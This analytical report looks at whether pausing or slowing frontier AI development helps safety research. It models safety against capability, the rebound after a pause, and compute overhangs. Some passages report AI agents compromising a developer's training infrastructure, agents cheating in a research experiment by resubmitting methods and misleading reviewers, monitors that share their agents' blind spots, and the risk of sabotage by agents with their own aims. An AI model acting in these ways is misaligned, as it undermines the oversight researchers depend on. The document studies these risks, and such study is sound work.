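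These numbers are uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check the reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The index behind the 1.9 figure consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

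Safety research has no comparable index, so nobody can say whether it sped up by more or less than 1.9 times. There are good reasons to expect it to lag. Reinforcement learning relies on automatic checks, so models improve fastest at work that a computer can check. Agents then use the same kind of check to search for better methods. People can also use a result sooner when they don't have to spend days deciding whether to believe it. These advantages all apply to making a program faster or raising a mathematics score, but not to establishing that a model has no hidden aims.

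Automation also helps more when feedback is fast. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour of training. They expect some harder failures to appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, even if automation helped with both.

However, some safety research is easy to check, and some capability research is hard to check. Resistance to jailbreaks is easy to score, while choosing a promising new way to design models takes the kind of judgement that the agents lacked. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, replying to METR's report, summarised it as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).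 Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If much of it does, the need for human judgement limits capability research as well as safety research.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much these differences could matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into it when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

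overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes 80% of capability work and 50% of safety work ten times as fast. Capability research overall then becomes about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers get more safety work done each year but only about half as much for each step in capability, so the yearly figure alone would make automation look helpful.

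In this example, developers could make up the difference by doubling the resources for safety, if doubling them also doubled the results. Anthropic says that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July. Doubling that share to 12% would take only about a sixteenth of the computing power that capability research receives. But more computing power does little to speed up work waiting for human judgement.

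The same disclosure also hints at which side uses AI more. In research that AI systems carried out themselves, safety's share was about 12%, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports. Suppose both percentages describe the same pool of work, and let *f* be the fraction of all research computing power that AI-run research uses. The AI-run fraction on each side is then

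safety: 0.12f / 0.06 = 2f
capability: 0.88f / 0.94 ≈ 0.94f

By this measure, safety research at Anthropic was about twice as automated as capability research. This is some evidence against the lag, but it comes from a single week at one company and measures computing power, not results. Anthropic also counted work that served both purposes equally as capability work, so safety's true share may be higher. Even so, about seven times as much AI-run research went to capability as to safety.

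### Can people trust an unaligned system to do alignment research?

Automated safety research may also be circular. People want help with alignment because they don't know how to make powerful AI systems trustworthy, and the help would come from such systems. There is already some evidence that relying on them is risky. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after finding that its own agents had compromised it.

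*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next, and describes three ways it could fail. An agent with its own aims could sabotage the research. The agents and the people working with them could fail to find a solution, and know that they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices, so that people wrongly believe the next generation is safe. The paper concentrates on the third failure, which could happen without any bad intentions from the AI if people can't reliably tell good work from bad. It argues that this is true of many tasks in alignment research.

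The usual reply is that checking work is often easier than producing it. Someone who could not have invented a training method can still measure whether it makes a model more honest. Chen and colleagues designed their experiment around this advantage. Agents had to describe each method before seeing its result, monitors compared the description with the code, and the operating system blocked access to the final test. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

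The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and the researchers say their agents were not trying hard to hide it. The monitors were also the same model as most of the agents, so a monitor could easily make the same mistake as the agent it was checking. These safeguards are good evidence that people can manage the agents of 2026 on work with a clear test. The safeguards would be much weaker against a system that deliberately concealed its actions.

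The evidence that research is easier to check than to do is thin when there is no clear test. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts later criticised, and that the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. They take this as a sign that AI systems are better at judging research than at doing it. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. An outside AI reviewer also recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

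Even when work is easier to check than to produce, there can be more of it than people can check. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Anthropic also uses automatic monitors to check its agents' work. According to Mint, one of these monitors flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those records reach a person. People therefore rely on AI systems to select which work they check, which brings back part of the original problem.

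### When would automation help safety gain on capability?

Automation raises safety relative to capability when it lets researchers complete more sound safety research for each step in capability. For this to happen, AI systems would have to speed up the slowest parts of safety research, which at present seem to be choosing good questions and judging results that no test can score. Otherwise, developers would have to move enough labour and computing power to safety to offset a faster rise in capability. Checks on the research would also have to improve as the AI systems do, since research with hidden errors can make people less safe by persuading them to go ahead.

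All this has to happen before AI systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If they become good at open-ended alignment research only after that point, researchers would need to trust them before having the means to align them. The Sonnet 5 experiment is mildly encouraging because a weaker model did useful work on a stronger one, but the two were close in capability and the failures were already known. The margin between current models and dangerous ones may also be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

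A pause changes these conditions, because capability stops rising while the existing agents keep working. If it began in late 2026, researchers would lose only the better agents still to come, but the pause would not by itself direct the work to safety. When OpenAI restricted its most capable model in August 2026, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power within a week.

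## If safety depends on capability, when does slowing down help?

How safe people are when AI systems reach the dangerous threshold depends on how fast safety research progresses at each capability level and how long developers spend at that level. Fast progress at a level helps little if developers move through that level quickly. A small model makes this relationship exact. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

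Call capability *C*. Let *s(C)* be the safety research rate at that level and *v(C)* the speed at which capability grows there. Developers spend 1/*v(C)* years on each unit of capability, so

safety at the threshold = ∫ s(C) / v(C) dC

where the integral runs from today's level up to the dangerous threshold. If researchers produce 3 units of safety a year over some stretch of capability, and developers take six months to cross it, that stretch contributes 1.5 units. The units have no natural size, so only comparisons between totals mean anything.

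Economists have begun to use similar accounting. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) adds up the danger from AI by capability level instead of by month, again using the time developers spend on each unit of capability.

### Slowing down evenly

If developers halve their speed at every capability level, *v(C)* becomes *v(C)*/2, each stretch of capability takes twice as long, and the integral doubles. This is true whatever the shape of *s(C)*. Even if research is nearly useless until the final months before the threshold, the total still doubles, because that final period also lasts twice as long.

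Premise 1, that useful safety research depends on capable models, doesn't by itself show that slowing down is harmful. It implies that some periods are more valuable for safety research than others, but an even slowdown lengthens the valuable periods along with the rest.

This matters because the most prominent proposal of 2026 is for a slowdown, not a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, whose 2023 essay made much of the case for working at the frontier. The two positions are consistent, because someone can believe that research needs capable models and still want more time with each generation.

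The doubling does not show whether the larger total is enough. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei and the group disagree about how much safety research the problem requires, and no model of this kind can determine that.

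The result also holds only if the slowdown lasts until developers reach the threshold, or at least ends without a rebound. If the limits lapse early and developers make up the lost ground, the slowdown works like a pause.

### A pause and the jump after it

During a pause, capability stays at one level while researchers go on working. A pause of *T* years at level *C₀* therefore adds *s(C₀)* × *T* units of safety. If developers then jump to a higher level *C₁*, they skip the time they would have spent in between, and the research that would have happened there. The net effect is

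change in safety = s(C₀) × T − ∫ s(C) / v(C) dC

where this integral covers only the skipped levels, from *C₀* to *C₁*. If the jump goes past the threshold, the integral stops at the threshold.

AI Impacts' two pictures of catching up are the extreme cases of this formula. If progress resumes at its old speed, developers skip nothing, the second term is zero and a pause always helps. If they jump straight back to the curve they would have followed without the pause, they skip *T* years' worth of capability progress. The pause then replaces *T* years of research spread over higher capability levels with *T* years at the starting level, which is a net loss whenever research goes faster at those higher levels. AI Impacts asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of no progress followed by an instant jump to the same place. The answer depends on how steeply *s(C)*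 rises.

An example puts numbers on it. Measure capability in years' worth of progress at the normal speed, so that *v* = 1. Let the threshold be four years away, and let the safety research rate start at 1 unit a year and double with each year's worth of capability:

s(C) = 2^C

Without a pause, the total is

(2⁴ − 1) / ln 2 = 21.6 units

About 80% of that comes from the last two years, so the example takes premise 1 very seriously.

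Now let developers pause for two years immediately. Researchers gain 2 × 1 = 2 units. If developers catch up fully, they jump from level 0 to level 2 and researchers lose (2² − 1) / ln 2 = 4.3 units, so the total falls to 19.3. If developers regain only half of the lost progress, they jump to level 1, researchers lose 1.4 units and the total rises to 22.2. This table adds the other cases:

| | Developers regain nothing | Developers regain half | Developers regain everything |
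|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause now | 23.6 | 22.2 | 19.3 |
| Two-year pause after year three | 37.6 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

For comparison, the total is 21.6 without any pause and 43.3 if developers halve their speed throughout.

The immediate pause breaks even at a catch-up share of about 0.63. The simpler example at the start of the dispute, in which only research above level 7 counted, gave a similar figure of 60%, but this is a coincidence. The break-even share depends on the length of the pause and on how steeply the research rate rises. For a rate that grows exponentially at *g* per year's worth of capability, and a jump that stays below the threshold, it is

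break-even share = ln(1 + gT) / (gT)

In the example, *g* is ln 2, about 0.69. A six-month pause would do harm only if developers regained more than 86% of the lost progress, while a five-year pause would do harm above 43%. Steeper growth in the research rate also lowers this threshold. If the rate doubled with every six months' worth of capability, the threshold for the two-year pause would be 48%. If it doubled only with every two years' worth, the threshold would be 76%.

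Nobody knows how steep the real curve is. *Slowing AI crunch time*, a forum post on the period just before dangerous systems arrive, says that time in this period is, roughly speaking, more valuable than time before it, but that how much more is unclear even for particular goals. Part of the extra value is unrelated to studying better models. For instance, governments and companies may be willing to act only once the danger is close. The real catch-up share is just as uncertain, and depends on how much computing power and how many better methods would accumulate during the pause.

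Long pauses that begin early and end in a full rebound do worst in this model. If developers stop now for more than four years and then catch up completely, they jump straight past the threshold, and all the safety research done by then is on today's models. At 1 unit a year, the pause would have to last nearly 22 years to match the total without one. A pause that long would also postpone the danger by nearly 18 years, which many people would count as a success in itself, but the integral leaves that benefit out.

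### Why the late pause does better

The pause after year three gives 26.1 units even if developers regain all the progress they lost. Researchers are by then producing 8 units a year, so the two-year pause adds 16. Developers would have needed only one more year to reach the threshold, so the jump can eliminate at most the 11.5 units that researchers would have produced in that year.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar idea among the reasons people give for not slowing down now, which is that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. The example's arithmetic supports this only if the pause is long enough. A one-year pause after year three, followed by full catch-up, gives 18.1 units, which is worse than no pause, because developers wait a year at level 3 and then skip a year in which the research rate would have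 risen from 8 to 16.

The favourable figure also leaves out an alarming jump in capability. With full catch-up, developers go from level 3 to level 5 in one step, passing the danger threshold at level 4. Researchers know more than they would have without the pause, but they learned none of it from systems just below the threshold. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the jump does harm beyond the loss of research time.

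### Does a jump do extra damage?

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay for the 2023 debate, Belrose argued that a jump in capability is dangerous mainly because people can no longer use well-tested systems from one generation to help them align the next. The new system may be far more capable than its overseers and every AI they trust, so they have little time to notice a fault and may be unable to fix it. Belrose thought almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from scenarios like this, and that even moderately abrupt progress was much riskier than smooth progress.

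If Belrose is right, the integral understates the harm of a jump. It assumes that safety gained at one level of capability keeps its full value at higher levels, so 26 units gathered at level 3 protect people at level 5 as well as 26 units gathered on the way there. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* provides some evidence for Belrose's worry, since it found that supervision failed more often across wider gaps in ability. A jump would widen the gap between the best system that people have tested and the one they need to supervise.

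Gan does allow safety knowledge to fade as capability advances. In one version, half of it survives as AI goes from being able to automate software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But the loss depends only on how far capability has advanced, so a sudden jump causes no more loss than a gradual climb over the same distance. Belrose argues that the size of the steps matters. Nobody has measured which description is more accurate.

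There are two reasons to think the extra damage is limited. First, Belrose expects smooth progress because returns on computing power diminish fairly sharply, so it takes a great deal more of it to make a model somewhat better. If so, a stockpile built up during a pause would also add less capability than its size suggests. Second, a developer with plenty of computing power after a pause wouldn't have to skip the intermediate models. It could train a model slightly better than the old one, then another slightly better than that, and use each to help test the next. The jump removes the time that competition would otherwise have left for studying each model, but a regulator could restore some of it.

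Before the pause debate, there was a similar dispute over whether safety researchers should improve commercial AI systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He argued in part that without this work people would underestimate AI for longer, which would slow progress now and make it faster later. Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that progress compounds, so a small early push can make the first lethal system arrive much sooner. It added that if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano did, their small pushes would add up. In the model, Christiano's argument requires early progress to lower the speed at higher levels, where research is most productive. If early progress raises that speed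 instead, as Conjecture expected, the push leaves less time at every level.

### How long would an overhang take to use up?

So far we have assumed that the jump is instantaneous. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that researchers lose much time to an overhang only if developers use it up within about a year.

The example gives roughly the same result. If the immediate two-year pause creates an overhang of two years' worth of capability, and developers need some time to use it up before they return to their normal speed, the total rises by about 2.2 units for every year they need. The pause breaks even if using up the overhang takes about 13 months, and it helps if that takes longer.

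This calculation assumes that the fast stretch ends at level 2, well below the threshold. But a comment under Belrose's essay suggests that after a temporary slowdown, progress "may gradually partially catch up to the pre-slowing trend", so that powerful AI arrives later but the final stretch before it is shorter. In the example, this can be worse than a sudden jump. Suppose developers pause for two years and then move 50% faster than normal until they reach the threshold. They reach it eight months later than they would have without the pause, but researchers accumulate only 16.4 units, fewer than the 19.3 they get when developers jump straight back to the old curve.

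An early jump removes time only at low capability levels, where safety research is slow, while a lasting increase in speed shortens every stage, including the last year before the threshold, when more than half of the total research is done. In the example, a speed increase of about 10%, kept up until the threshold, cancels the whole benefit of the two-year pause, even though dangerous AI still arrives more than a year and a half later than it would have without the pause. So if late research is worth much more than early research, the date when dangerous AI arrives is a poor guide to how much a pause has helped.

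This weakens the reply in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*. An overhang that takes years to use up is reassuring if developers are back at their normal speed by the time they approach the threshold. But if the extra computing power is still speeding them up at that point, a slow rebound is worse than a fast one.

Gan gives a worked example of such a rebound. In this model, capability grows with the computing power a developer devotes to research and with the help its own models provide, and computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Without a pause, development takes 18 months from start to finish. If the developer stops for the first 12 months and then resumes with its usual share of computing power, it has more computing power at every stage than it would have had without the pause. By Gan's formula, it finishes only about 5 months late and passes the last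 level about 35% faster. Gan took the assumptions about computing power from a scenario or chose them for illustration, so these numbers aren't a forecast. But the example shows how continued hardware growth alone can cause a gradual, partial rebound.

However, developers are less likely to catch up fully after a pause than the accumulation of hardware alone would suggest. AI Impacts points out that developers learn by doing, so a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if they had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. A pause interrupts this learning. It also interrupts the cycle in which AI progress brings revenue, investment, recruits and AI tools that speed up research, which all lead to further progress.

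### When more time stops helping

In the example, a second year at the same level is worth as much as the first. In practice the returns may diminish, as supporters of frontier research expect.

Suppose the rate halves with each year that researchers spend at one level. The immediate two-year pause then yields 1.1 units instead of 2, and it does harm if developers regain more than about 40% of the lost progress. The late pause loses more. With full catch-up, its total drops from 26.1 to 18.8, below the 21.6 without a pause. Diminishing returns are less of a problem for an even slowdown. Halving the speed might not fully double the total, but extra time at each level can't reduce it.

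Amodei is optimistic, calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He is one informed person arguing for a slowdown, but his view fits the recent experiments on existing models.

A pause might also shrink the budget for safety research, because frontier companies pay for much of that research out of revenue and investment that depend on growth. If the pause cut the research rate by a quarter, the break-even share for the immediate pause would fall from 0.63 to 0.51. But developers would also have less to spend on catching up, so the actual share would probably fall too.

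A pause could instead raise the research rate if developers moved their idle computing power to safety. Gan assumes that a developer normally gives 50% of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety. Moving the whole 50% to safety would multiply the safety share by 11, but returns diminish so strongly in this scenario that learning would be only 2.16 times as fast. In the example, this would raise the gain from the immediate pause from 2 units to 4.3, which equals the loss from a full rebound. Even someone who expected complete catch-up would then have no reason to think the pause harmful, though getting developers to move the computing power would be the hard part.

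The safety field may also grow over time, regardless of what AI systems can do. Students graduate, institutions form and slow theoretical projects finish. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated sooner or later. If this takes until about 2045, today's safety community will have had some 20 more years to gather resources and understand the problem. If such growth also raised the research rate in the example by 20% a year, an immediate two-year pause would break even at a catch-up share of about 0.87 instead of 0.63. The pause would still do harm if the rebound were complete, because AI would reach the threshold on the same date and the field would have had no extra time to grow.

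### Time near the threshold is also dangerous

The integral counts time with powerful systems only as an opportunity for research, but those systems can also do damage while people study them. Gan (2026) describes this trade-off in *Agreements Have a Clock*. When developers slow down, they reach each capability level with more safety knowledge, but they spend more months exposed to the dangers of each level.

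Both of Gan's papers separate the danger of using a system, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Unless researchers learn something in the extra time, slowing down increases the danger from use and leaves the danger from training unchanged. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, one rule cuts the computing power for capability research enough that 18 months of progress takes 30 months. If safety research produced nothing, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An even slowdown therefore always gives safety research more time, but it lowers the risk only if that research is productive enough.

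In one case, the same accounts imply the opposite of the overhang objection. If we again assume that safety research produces nothing and computing power keeps growing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because progress rebounds afterwards and developers spend less time at the levels where systems are most dangerous to have around. Gan notes that this result holds only if the danger of an advance rises no more than in proportion to its speed, and that the overhang worry amounts to denying this condition.

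Nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing risk. Gan sets this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant and the old path resumed afterwards, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The 40% originally described a system of outside safety assessments, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same pause, describes applying that figure to the pause as a modelling assumption. Gan's results show what follows from a guess about productivity and are not independent evidence that a pause would work.

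### Nobody knows where the threshold is

The example put the threshold four years away. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* counts this sort of knowledge among the hidden assumptions of the overhang objection, and it turns out to matter a great deal. The next table shows the total at the threshold for four possible distances, always with full catch-up:

| Threshold, in years from now at normal speed | No pause | Two-year pause now | Two-year pause after year three |
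|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| 6 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 72.3 |

The early pause helps only if the danger is very close. If the threshold is more than two years away, the pause reduces the total by a fixed 2.3 units, which is about 10% when the threshold is four years away and less than 3% when it is six.

The late pause is a bigger gamble. It comes too late if the threshold is less than three years away and helps a great deal if the threshold is four years away. If the threshold is six years away, it does much more harm than the early pause, because the jump skips two years of very productive research and still leaves developers short of the threshold. With full catch-up, a two-year pause in this example helps only if it begins when the threshold is no more than about 1.25 years of capability progress away. Developers who can't locate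 the threshold that precisely can't know whether they are pausing at the right time.

Pausing is less of a gamble when the catch-up share is lower. Below 0.63, either pause helps at any of these distances, as long as it starts before developers cross the threshold. An even slowdown that lasts until they cross it doubles the total in every row and doesn't require guessing where the threshold is.

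## How much computing power would build up during a pause?

The catch-up share depends partly on hardware. If chips get cheaper during a pause and companies install more of them, developers can start much larger training runs as soon as the pause ends. A commenter at AI Impacts suggested that this sets AI apart from many other technologies, where progress depends on research into the technology itself. In the commenter's view, AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI".

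### Why training runs keep growing

The computing power that developers use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI development. A run can grow because its developer spends more on it or because each dollar buys more computing. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the performance that a dollar of chip spending buys has risen by 49% a year. Together these roughly account for the trend:

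3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Bigger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth in computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

The extra money pays for more chips and for more time on them. Epoch AI measured these factors in frontier models published since 2018. Each year, the chips in a training run became about 1.41 times as fast, developers used about 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted about 1.53 times as long. A cap that applied only to large training runs would affect each factor differently:

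| What makes runs larger | Growth per year | Under a cap on large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | Continues, because other users also want better chips |
| More chips per run | 1.69× | Stops for the runs, but companies still install chips for other work |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | Stops, and nothing accumulates |
| More money per run | 3.5× | Stops, but can resume if investors are still willing |

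The last row overlaps with the others, since money pays for the chips and the time.

Developers can't save up training time during a pause. They could make the first run afterward longer, but the model would then arrive later, so longer runs wouldn't contribute to a sudden jump. Training runs are also close to a practical limit on length. Chips and methods keep improving, so instead of starting a run longer than that limit, a developer does better to wait and use the improved ones. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029.

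Chips do accumulate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 large systems built between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold. Each year, their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled.

The largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. A company could therefore have trained a much larger model even without a pause if it had given up its other work. Developers normally need the extra capacity for experiments and products, so it isn't idle. But the size of the largest run depends on how developers choose to use their chips as well as on how many they have.

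Spending on new hardware is still rising. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Epoch projected more than $1 trillion for 2027.

### What the chips would do during a pause

Large training runs use only a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

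Frontier developers also use much of their computing power for things other than training. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs made up about 10% of such spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

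If all five leading developers resembled OpenAI, their final runs would use less than

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5%

of the world's AI computing power. This is a rough figure, because it combines different years and treats spending as a measure of use. A cap would also stop some of the larger experiments. Still, nearly all the chips would have other work to do during a pause, and companies would have reasons to keep buying them.

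When the cap ended, developers could use those chips to train a larger model. Epoch estimates that a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. Under a cap at GPT-4's scale, it could have kept dozens of permitted runs going, then used many of the same chips for one much larger run when the cap ended.

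The chips in a large training run need to exchange data quickly, which is easier when they are in one place. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Developers can spread a run over several sites, though this takes more engineering.

Developers could also use the chips to run many copies of a new model. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Agent capacity grew faster because software and chip designs have become better suited to running agents. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

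A pause in training would not stop this growth, so the first new model afterwards could run on far more machines than if developers had built it on the original schedule. At 4.6-fold growth a year, a two-year delay would allow about 21 times as many copies. A pause that leaves chip production alone therefore enlarges the overhang in both senses. Safety researchers who worry mainly about one very capable system would care about a different part of the stock of chips than those who worry about millions of cooperating systems.

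### The estimate of a 32,000-fold jump

A commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* gave a much more alarming figure. The commenter imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics cards. The previous generation had brought a fourfold improvement in running AI models, so three more would give a factor of 4³, or 64. Better algorithms would contribute at least as much again, and the amount companies were willing to spend on a run would double each year:

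64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

Epoch's data let us check each factor:

| Factor | Assumed growth per year | Recent growth per year | Over three years at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 4× | 1.49× | 3.3×, instead of 64× |
| Algorithms | 4× | 3× (range 2–6×) | 27×, instead of 64× |
| Spending per run | 2× | 3.5× | 43×, instead of 8× |

The first factor is nearly 20 times too large. The commenter assumed a new generation every year, each four times as good as the last, but the return on average chip spending has improved much more slowly than that. The figure for algorithms is plausible if progress continued at full speed through the pause. The spending figure is cautious compared with the recent trend, but that trend comes from years when each new model helped to raise money for the next, so it might not continue during a pause.

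If we keep the commenter's assumption about spending and correct the other two factors, the jump is about 700-fold. Only about 26-fold of this is computing power. The rest comes from better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same number of operations.

Even the corrected figure has to be compared with what would happen without a pause. At recent rates, training runs would become 125 times as large in three years, and with better algorithms they would be as effective as runs about 3,400 times as large. The pause therefore turns part of ordinary progress into a single step, rather than creating a 700-fold improvement that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The commenter's figure is what three years of progress would produce at rates well above the real ones, if the pause prevented none of it.

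The commenter also argued that large, discontinuous changes are risky in themselves. That argument applies even if the jump doesn't exceed normal progress, and a 700-fold step would still be far larger than developers are used to.

### Would companies keep buying chips?

The essayist replied that the commenter had treated chip supply as independent of demand. Nvidia plans its products around the orders it expects. The essayist took the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, so they would be even more cautious if their biggest customers needed fewer chips. The commenter saw other causes for the shortage, including physical limits on how fast anyone can build things and Nvidia's near-monopoly, which lets it profit from selling fewer chips at higher prices. The commenter also noted that Nvidia makes graphics cards for video games.

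The last point has become much weaker since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Demand from gamers couldn't replace much of that.

This investment may also be sensitive to bad news. In June 2026, Epoch found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Further increases would then depend more on reserves and outside finance, and lenders care about future growth. A pause would also interrupt the cycle of progress and investment that Pilz and colleagues credit with much of the recent growth in AI hardware.

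The counter-reply is that people already want to use existing models far more than they can. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- to fourfold. The price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. With demand this high, if a pause freed chips from training, other users would quickly take them up. Something similar happened inside OpenAI when it restricted its most capable model in August 2026.

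Unmet demand would probably support chip purchases for the first year or so of a pause. Whether purchases would hold up after that is less clear, because some demand has come from models getting better at programming and at working as agents. If models stopped improving, companies could still find new uses for them, but tenfold annual growth probably wouldn't last.

Early in a pause, companies would still be finishing chip factories and data centres they had begun before it. A chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two. Another commenter under the forum essay expected existing commitments to delay any cut in hardware research by a few years.

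After a long pause, the same delays would slow the recovery. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this point about government quotas on chip production. If factories were already working at full capacity, lifting a quota might produce no extra chips for several years.

The reply about falling investment is therefore weak for a pause of one or two years but much stronger for a ten-year pause. It is also weaker if people expect the pause to end soon, because companies might buy chips in advance. Chips left idle by a strict pause would be a separate problem. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress when the agreement ended.

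### From computing power to a catch-up share

Suppose that the computing power used for a training run would grow fivefold a year without a pause, and that the amount developers could use for one run would double each year during a pause. This assumed doubling is faster than the improvement in computing per dollar alone, but slower than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

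After *T* years, developers could start a run 2ᵀ times as large as their last one. Without the pause, it would have been 5ᵀ times as large. Each doubling of computing power tends to bring a roughly similar gain in capability, so we should compare logarithms instead of the sizes themselves:

catch-up share = ln(2ᵀ) / ln(5ᵀ) = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43

Developers would regain the same share of the lost progress however long the pause lasted. After a two-year pause, they could train with 4 times as much computing power as before, compared with 25 times if they had never stopped. They would immediately regain about 10 months of normal progress and still be about 14 months behind.

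The result depends on how fast usable computing power grows during the pause:

| Growth per year | What it assumes | Catch-up share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | Budgets stay fixed and only chips improve | 0.25 |
| 2× | The assumption above | 0.43 |
| 2.5× | Usable computing power keeps pace with new chip sales | 0.57 |
| 3.3× | It keeps pace with the largest data centre | 0.74 |

In the earlier example where the safety research rate doubled with each year's worth of capability, an immediate two-year pause did harm if the catch-up share exceeded about 0.63. Usable computing power would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to push the share that high without other advances. This is possible if companies keep building giant data centres at the recent pace, but not if investment falls much. Any algorithmic progress during the pause would also help developers catch up.

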